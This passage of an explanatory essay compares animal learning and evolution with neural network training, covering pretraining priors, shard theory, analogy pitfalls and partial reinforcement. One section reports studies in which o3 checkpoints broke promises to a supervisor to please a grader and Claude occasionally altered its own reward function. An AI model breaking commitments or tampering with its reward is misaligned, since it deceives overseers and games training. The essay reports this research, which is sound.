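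Both studies compare the noise to spontaneous activity in the brain before birth. *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"*, a press release from the researchers' university, KAIST, describes the noise training as a stage in which the model learns that it knows nothing yet. Both the brain and the network adjust their connections before they receive any real input. But the waves in an unborn animal's retina make neighbouring cells fire together, which lets the visual system learn which cells are neighbours. Independent random pixels carry no such information. The brain also has no labels for its spontaneous activity. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) follows biology more closely by simulating the prenatal environment.

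### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, would expect most of these starting biases to lose their value. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that researchers tend to build in what they know because that is one of the few ways to improve a system if computing power stays the same, but that computing power keeps growing and simpler methods that use it eventually perform better.

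The distilled prior mostly fits this pattern. It lowered perplexity by 11% in the small network with little text, by 3% in the largest network with half the text, and by 0.5% in the largest network with all of it. The results of Stern and colleagues also fit, since the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens, which is very little for a modern language model. The gains at 3 and 7 billion weights are the main evidence against this pattern.

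Convolution has lasted longer, and Sutton counts it among the few ideas about vision that modern networks still use. It also reduces the computation needed, so it is partly a way of using computation well. Sutton's lesson is also a doubtful objection to cellular automata, because they contain no human knowledge of language and a computer can generate as many as needed.

The lesson is more about what happens when computation grows than when data run out. Lee, Han and colleagues cite a forecast that good text will be nearly exhausted by 2028. If so, a bias that lets a network learn from less text could become more valuable even as computing becomes cheaper. Young animals also have to learn from limited experience.

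### Karpathy and Sutton on animals

Sutton also wants AI agents to learn from their own experience, as animals do, instead of from human-written text. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied in an October 2025 essay that MarketNews reposted. He argues that animals do not learn from scratch, because evolution has already set up their brains. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, he says, but they can pretrain networks on text from the internet. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution," he writes. He grants that animals learn almost nothing by being shown correct answers, as networks do in pretraining, but says that pretraining gets billions of weights to a point where reinforcement learning can begin. RLVR supports this part of his argument, since it would add nothing without pretraining.

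Karpathy does not think the result resembles an animal. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, he said that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" (quoted in Willison, 2025) because they are not training by evolution. He therefore claims that pretraining fills the role of evolution through a different process.

Patel objected that evolution has to fit everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA. That figure counts a full byte for each base pair; at two bits each, it is the 0.8 gigabytes of the genomic bottleneck. He thinks evolution finds a way of learning, while pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy agreed that the genome must contain learning algorithms, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He added that animals use reinforcement learning mostly for skills such as movement, not for intelligence. Mowshowitz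 disagrees and thinks people also use it for thinking. If Karpathy is right, using rewards to train a model to reason has no close counterpart in animals.

### Can the genome specify values?

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who proposed shard theory, compare training a network with the learning a person does within a lifetime. Some AI safety researchers use evolution to warn that a network might end up pursuing something other than its training objective, since natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, yet people use contraception. Pope and Turner reply that evolution changed genomes and never trained the connections in anyone's brain. They would study how a person's values form from rewards and experience to understand how training produces values.

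Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the genome cannot, for example, wire up a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes a person afraid, because the person has not yet learned the concept of death. An engineer who wants an AI to value trees has the same problem. The trained network will probably contain some concept of a tree, but before training nobody can say where it will be or how the network will encode it. The engineer therefore cannot write a program in advance that detects the concept and rewards the AI when the concept is active.

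The genome can use signals whose location it controls. For example, it could connect a simple detector of cute faces to the cells that carry signals out of the retina. Turner concludes that the genome specifies fairly simple machinery, such as sensory detectors and ways of learning, and that most values develop from these.

Turner cites people who are blind from birth to answer the objection that concepts might form in roughly the same place in everyone, which would let the genome specify their location. Their brains organise themselves very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does.

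Commenters on the essay suggest other routes. In one, called proxy matching, the genome supplies a crude detector that is right often enough during an early period to train a better one. In imprinting, for example, a chick's loose innate preference for heads and necks normally leads it to its mother, whom it then learns to recognise. Another commenter points out that bodies regulated hunger and mating long before large brains evolved, so the genome could connect new learning circuits to those older signals without having to find any learned concept.

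Both routes are consistent with the narrow claim that the genome cannot directly detect a learned concept, but they make that claim less important because indirect methods can still produce reliable and quite specific values. *The heritability of human values* criticises shard theory on the ground that genes influence people's values. But heritability does not show how genes do this, since they could alter values by making someone slightly more fearful or more sensitive to company.

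Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, gives innate drives a larger and more active role. He accepts that much of the brain can start with random connections and still have useful structure, as an untrained convolutional network does. But in a comment on the heritability essay, he argues that the innate reward system changes over a lifetime through development, not learning, as when sex drive rises at puberty. On this view, a person's training resembles reinforcement learning in which the designer keeps revising the reward.

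### Comparing the processes

The table compares evolution and learning within a life with the pretraining of a language model.

| | Evolution | Learning within a life | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What improves | Survival and reproduction | Predictions and rewards, partly set by innate drives | Probability given to the next token |
| What it passes on | The genome | Nothing directly, though people teach one another | All the weights |
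| How much information | At most 0.8 gigabytes in humans | None through the genome | About 14 gigabytes for 7 billion weights of 16 bits each |
| Whether the result keeps learning | Yes, for life | Yes | Only if developers train it further |

Karpathy's comparison fits the order of events, since evolution and pretraining both come before later learning and give it a starting point. It fits poorly in other respects. Evolution gets roughly one result per life, the number of surviving offspring, while pretraining gets a correct answer for every token. Evolution also passes on instructions for growing a brain, while pretraining passes on the finished weights, which encode millions of particular facts.

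Pretraining changes a network in a way that is closer to learning within a lifetime than to evolution, as Pope and Turner hold, because it adjusts the connections of one learner in response to what that learner encounters. But a person starts with an inherited brain and inherited drives, while an untrained model starts with random weights. What a person learns is also lost when they die, whereas a developer can copy a model's weights exactly and start many further training runs from them.

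Sutton's objection is strongest on continued learning. A language model can use information within a conversation, but its weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. Karpathy agrees that this is a serious gap, and Willison quotes him complaining that nobody can just tell a model something and have it remember. Further training could close the gap in principle, but long sequences of training can reduce a network's ability to learn.

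Meta-learning is a better match for evolution than pretraining is. It evaluates a set of starting weights by how well a copy performs after learning, then discards what the copy learned, just as a parent's memories do not reach its children. McCoy and Griffiths do not claim that meta-learning explains where human biases came from, and their method still copies every weight. Shuvaev and colleagues limited the information passed on, but they evaluated their network before it learned anything for itself. Pretraining does not select starting weights by how well a copy later learns, and it does not limit the information they carry.

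## Common errors in carrying findings from animals to machines

Most comparisons between animals and networks, like the one between evolution and pretraining, are only partly accurate. Researchers go wrong when they rely on a comparison where it doesn't hold, or when they reject all of it because part of it fails.

### Similar curves, different causes

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine how neuroscientists argue from networks to brains. A typical argument starts with a correlation between a network's activity and measurements from people, and concludes that the network does what people do. A network that worked as people do would show this correlation, but inferring from the correlation that a network works as people do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

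Two systems can behave the same way but work differently. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that look alike and keep the same time, one clockwork and one digital. Opening the clockwork one wouldn't show how the digital one works. They also point out that if a match proved that a network works like a brain, a mismatch should prove that it doesn't. But when an invisible change to a photograph of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon, researchers usually conclude that the network needs adjusting.

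The best reply is that scientists can rarely prove a cause and have to settle for the best available explanation. Guest and Martin accept that this kind of reasoning has the same logical form as the fallacy, and say that it works only when there are good explanations to choose from. The strength of the evidence from a match also depends on how often a match would occur without a shared cause. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a brain and a network share a cause, and that a shared cause would produce matching curves 90% of the time. If different causes would also produce a match 60% of the time, seeing one raises the chance of a shared cause only to 27%. If different causes would produce a match only 5% of the time, the chance rises to 82%. Many unrelated processes produce a curve that rises once and falls once, so a match between two such curves is weak evidence of a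 shared cause. Pawlak's experiment on blurred images was more informative because he changed the suspected cause, the learning rate.

A network can refute the claim that an effect can have only one cause. The two-pathway network shows a critical period without a biological timetable, so competition between inputs is sufficient to produce one. Whether competition has this effect in kittens must be tested in kittens. Experimenters have started the critical period early in animals by strengthening inhibition, so inhibition is a cause there, even though a network can have a critical period without it. Both causes may operate together. The proposal to treat ordinary learning as the null hypothesis for human critical periods would require more evidence from those who favor another explanation, but it is not evidence about the cause.

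Vision researchers have long argued over the same issue. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues (2023) reject the common claim that deep networks are the best models of how people recognise objects. They think the field relies too much on how well networks predict data, and they want models that explain experiments that change one variable to test a hypothesis. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives an example in which a network seemed to classify figures as people do. When the experimenters kept each figure's parts but swapped the upper and lower ones, people changed their answers and the network did not. It had learned the parts, which were enough to classify the training examples correctly.

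The published replies disagree about how serious this is. Schrimpf and colleagues object that Bowers and colleagues offer no alternative models and avoid the public benchmarks that compare models with the brain. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework that can cover many mental processes, whereas psychologists tend to study one phenomenon at a time. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) accepts the criticism and adds that networks' strategies are moving further from human ones as networks become larger and more accurate. Schrimpf's point is a good reason to keep using networks, but the best available model can still be wrong about the cause.

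### Unequal clocks and unequal tests

To compare a network's critical period with an animal's, an experimenter has to choose a measure of the network's age. In the main experiment with blurred photographs, lasting harm began to appear when the blur continued past epoch 40. At that point the network is 20% of the way through its 200 epochs. But its learning rate falls by 3% per epoch, so if age means the sum of the learning rates so far, the network is 70% of the way through. It has processed two million images, which a chick taking in ten images a second for half of each day would see in under five days. Only 50,000 of those images were distinct, and the chick would see that many in less than an hour and a half.

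There are so many ways to measure time in development and training that a researcher who chooses one after seeing the results can make almost any two critical periods line up. Comparing the order of events can avoid this problem. In people, for example, vulnerability ends before the ability matures for perceiving overall motion, but after it matures for visual acuity. Anyone who claims that a network "has the human pattern" therefore has to specify which one.

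A test can also be harder for one subject than for another for reasons unrelated to what they know. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between what a creature knows (competence) and what it does in a test (performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Poor hand control had hidden what they knew. A failure is stronger evidence of missing competence if it persists after the experimenter removes the obstacle. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some signs but never the grammar.

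Firestone suggests three ways to make such comparisons fairer, each taken from an experiment that changed how researchers saw a difference:

- Give the machine human limits. When researchers made altered images that had to fool networks looking through a simulated retina, the images also fooled people who saw them briefly.
- Give people the machine's limits. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects. People who had to choose from the network's own labels agreed with it more often than chance.
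- Use different materials for each. People recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a certain point, when their accuracy collapses. Networks declined gradually on patches chosen for people, but collapsed in the same way on patches chosen for networks.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data behind the second result and challenged its conclusion, although people still agreed with the network more often than chance.

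A network's defenders may explain away every failure as a problem of performance rather than ability. They should have to name the obstacle, remove it and show that the failure disappears. Firestone gives a case in which the failure remained. Nine convolutional networks could easily learn whether one shape enclosed another, but did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Neither blurry vision nor a restricted choice of labels could explain this. The distinction between performance and ability also matters for forgetting, as the savings in the speech networks showed.

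### Words that carry a theory

Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, raise concerns about applying words such as "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind" (the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others) to software. They argue that this can confuse scientists, suggest that a program has moral or legal status, and make people overlook kinds of processing that have no name yet.

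Psychologists have tried since 1978 to determine whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. This is difficult partly because an animal can pass some of the tests with a simple rule, such as expecting others to go where they saw food placed. In 2018, a network called ToMnet passed traditional tests after training only on the behaviour of simulated agents. Most psychologists would say that it predicted behaviour without attributing beliefs. Even so, Shevlin and Halina approve of how ToMnet's developers borrowed the term, because they adopted the psychologists' tests and objections with it. ToMnet also showed that predicting behaviour is enough to pass, which is hard to establish in an animal whose full history nobody knows.

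Shevlin and Halina put "reinforcement" among the terms that people are unlikely to misunderstand, but the related word "reward" has caused more trouble. In ordinary speech, a reward is something the recipient wants, whereas in reinforcement learning it is a number that the training procedure uses to change weights. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that researchers had confused the two. He suggested replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" to see which of their conclusions still held.

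Turner concludes that a trained system need not seek reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which are mostly about rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out what the button does, but its training has not strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. A robot that cares about tidying also has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would make it care more about the button and less about rubbish. Turner responds to the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as a full bin.

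"Reward" is also ambiguous in theories of animals. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx notes that theorists expect reward to be simple enough to serve as an innate learning signal, and also to be what the animal is trying to obtain.

Critics have found two weaknesses in Turner's argument. He applied it to training methods that do not plan ahead, but such methods can produce a network that does plan, possibly to obtain reward. He also assumed that an agent early in training has no concept of reward, and so no thoughts about reward to strengthen, but a language model has already read about reward in pretraining. In a later defence of the essay, Turner withdraws the argument based on that assumption and says he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect it to arise spontaneously.

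The best recent evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and fine-tuned them on invented documents. One set described a grader (the automatic process that scores answers) that rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

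| Saved copy | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when the company's leadership wanted something else. In separate coding tests, models also favored the grader more as training went on. Their response to disagreements between other authorities changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that they had simply become more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

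Reinforcement learning can make models care about reward, contrary to one reading of Turner's essay, but his narrower claim is harder to refute. To count as a "reward optimizer" under his test, a model must reliably prefer getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward, and must try to influence the reward signal itself. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Højmark and colleagues did not apply Turner's test, and their measure does not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, though developers have reason to worry about both.

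### Dismissing a real likeness

Some people mistakenly reject every comparison between animals and networks because a network is not made of living cells. But two clocks made of different materials can both tell the time. Some findings about animals, such as the need for shaping when the target action never occurs, depend only on the structure of the task, so they can apply to networks too.

Another error is to judge nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what people can do. Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this "anthropofabulation". He observes that researchers seldom examine human performance as sceptically as the machine performance they compare with it. A ranking called Brain-Score, for example, rates networks by how closely they match human brain activity and behaviour. Firestone points out that a small child would almost certainly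 get a low score for behaviour despite having a human brain.

People and neural networks may fail the same test for different reasons, so a shared failure is no better evidence of a shared cause than a shared success is. What a system is made of also matters when an explanation depends on it. For instance, a treatment that breaks down perineuronal nets can't be applied to an artificial network, because it doesn't have any.

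### Occasional rewards and persistence

Animals rewarded only some of the time usually persist longer after rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* credits it to Humphreys and notes that most of the tests used animals, and *Avian Emotions* says it occurs in many species and under many conditions. A developer might reward a good habit only occasionally, hoping to make it last.

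A very simple model of learning predicts the opposite. The learner keeps an estimate $V$ of how much reward to expect and moves it 20% of the way towards each outcome $r$, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for none:

$$V \leftarrow V+0.2\,(r-V)$$

If every trial brings a reward, the estimate settles at 1.0. If a random half of them do, it hovers around 0.5. Once rewards stop, the estimate falls by 20% on each trial.

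| Trials without reward | Estimate after constant reward | Estimate after reward half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

If the learner gives up when its estimate falls below 0.1, it lasts 11 trials after constant reward and only 8 after partial reward. Other settings do not help. With a learning rate $\alpha$, a cut-off $\theta$ and a starting estimate $V_0$, the estimate reaches the cut-off after

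$$n=\frac{\ln(\theta/V_0)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

trials, which is always more for a higher starting estimate. If the learner gives up at a tenth of its own starting estimate instead, the two schedules tie. The model needs some other ingredient.

One candidate is the ability to notice that the situation has changed. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) explains that partial reward makes extinction harder to tell apart from training. Suppose an animal starts out 99% sure that the old rules still apply. If half of its training trials went unrewarded, each new unrewarded trial doubles the odds that rewards have stopped for good, and after seven that becomes the more likely explanation. If only 1% of training trials went unrewarded, one is enough. Gershman and colleagues cite a reinforcement learning agent that tells situations apart by the time since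 its last reward and does show the effect. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* also explains the effect through changing beliefs about a hidden situation.

Other theories do not require the animal to infer that the rules have changed. It might count the expected rewards that fail to arrive, as *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes. An animal that gives up after missing five expected rewards would keep responding for five trials if it had always been rewarded, and for ten if it had been rewarded half the time. *Avian Emotions* describes another possibility for trials that are close together. Partially rewarded animals have often responded just after an unrewarded trial and then received a reward, so remembering an unrewarded trial becomes one of their signals to respond. Animals that were always rewarded first have such a memory when the rewards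 stop.

Gershman and colleagues tested the effect of a noticeable change on rats that had learned to expect a shock after a tone. All the rats then heard 24 more tones. One group received no more shocks, a second received five that became less frequent, and a third received five that became more frequent. The last nine tones came without shocks for every group. A month later, the rats froze for 28% of the tone's duration in the first group, 22% in the second and 34% in the third. Apparently, gradual change weakened the old fear, while abrupt change led the rats to learn something new alongside it. The simple learner fails here too, because it cannot predict that fear will return.

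The partial-reward effect is less dependable than its reputation suggests. In *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025) trained mice with signals that differed in how often they preceded food but offered the same amount of food per second. In one design, a 20-second signal always preceded food and a 10-second signal did so half the time. With the rates matched, the proportion of rewarded trials had no effect on extinction, although an earlier experiment that also matched the rates had found the partial-reward effect. Even within animal research, the result can depend on whether researchers count trials or seconds.

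Nobody seems to have published a direct test in a current network. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) describes a recurrent network that loses an association in extinction and relearns it faster than it learns a new one, but it does not compare constant and partial reward. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), an agent received a reward for half its lever presses and then for none. The experimenters varied how long the first stage lasted, not how often the reward came.

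In language model training that compares each response with its group's average, a previously rewarded behaviour might not fade at all when rewards stop. Every response then scores zero, so the model has nothing to learn from, whatever the earlier reward schedule. The behaviour would fade only if another response began to earn a reward or another part of the training pushed against it.

A conversation would be a better place to look for the partial reinforcement effect. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave language models a numerical score after each response and included all the earlier responses and scores in the next prompt. The responses improved as this record grew, although the models' weights stayed fixed. An experimenter could give some models a record of only high scores and others a mix of high and low scores, then score every new response zero and count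 how many responses each model produces before changing its approach. A positive result would need careful interpretation, because a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of partial reinforcement, which the model might imitate.

### Questions to ask before relying on an analogy

*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) shows a better way to use an animal finding. The psychologist Edward Tolman had argued that animals learn about their surroundings without reward and reveal it once rewards begin. The researchers treated this as a hypothesis about language models and tested it on two tasks. A developer who wants to reward a good habit only half the time could likewise begin with these questions:

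- Does the finding hold in animals under similar conditions? Partial reward made no difference to extinction in the mice once the experimenters had matched the rate of food.
- Is the claim about behaviour, cause or method? The developer only needs the habit to last, so the network can differ from a pigeon in how it works.
- Does the network have what the explanation requires? If the effect depends on remembering recent rewards, it might appear within a conversation and be absent from training that treats each problem separately.
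- What counts as equal experience? Over the same number of trials, the partly rewarded model gets half as many rewards. It needs one comparison with equal trials and another with equal rewards.
- Does the test measure the habit or something that hides it? A model may stop showing a habit and still relearn it unusually fast.
- What result would count against the analogy? The developer should decide before the experiment how much longer the habit has to last, and accept a tie as a failure.
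- Would a simpler method do as well? Continuing to reward the habit occasionally after training might preserve it better than any schedule used during training.
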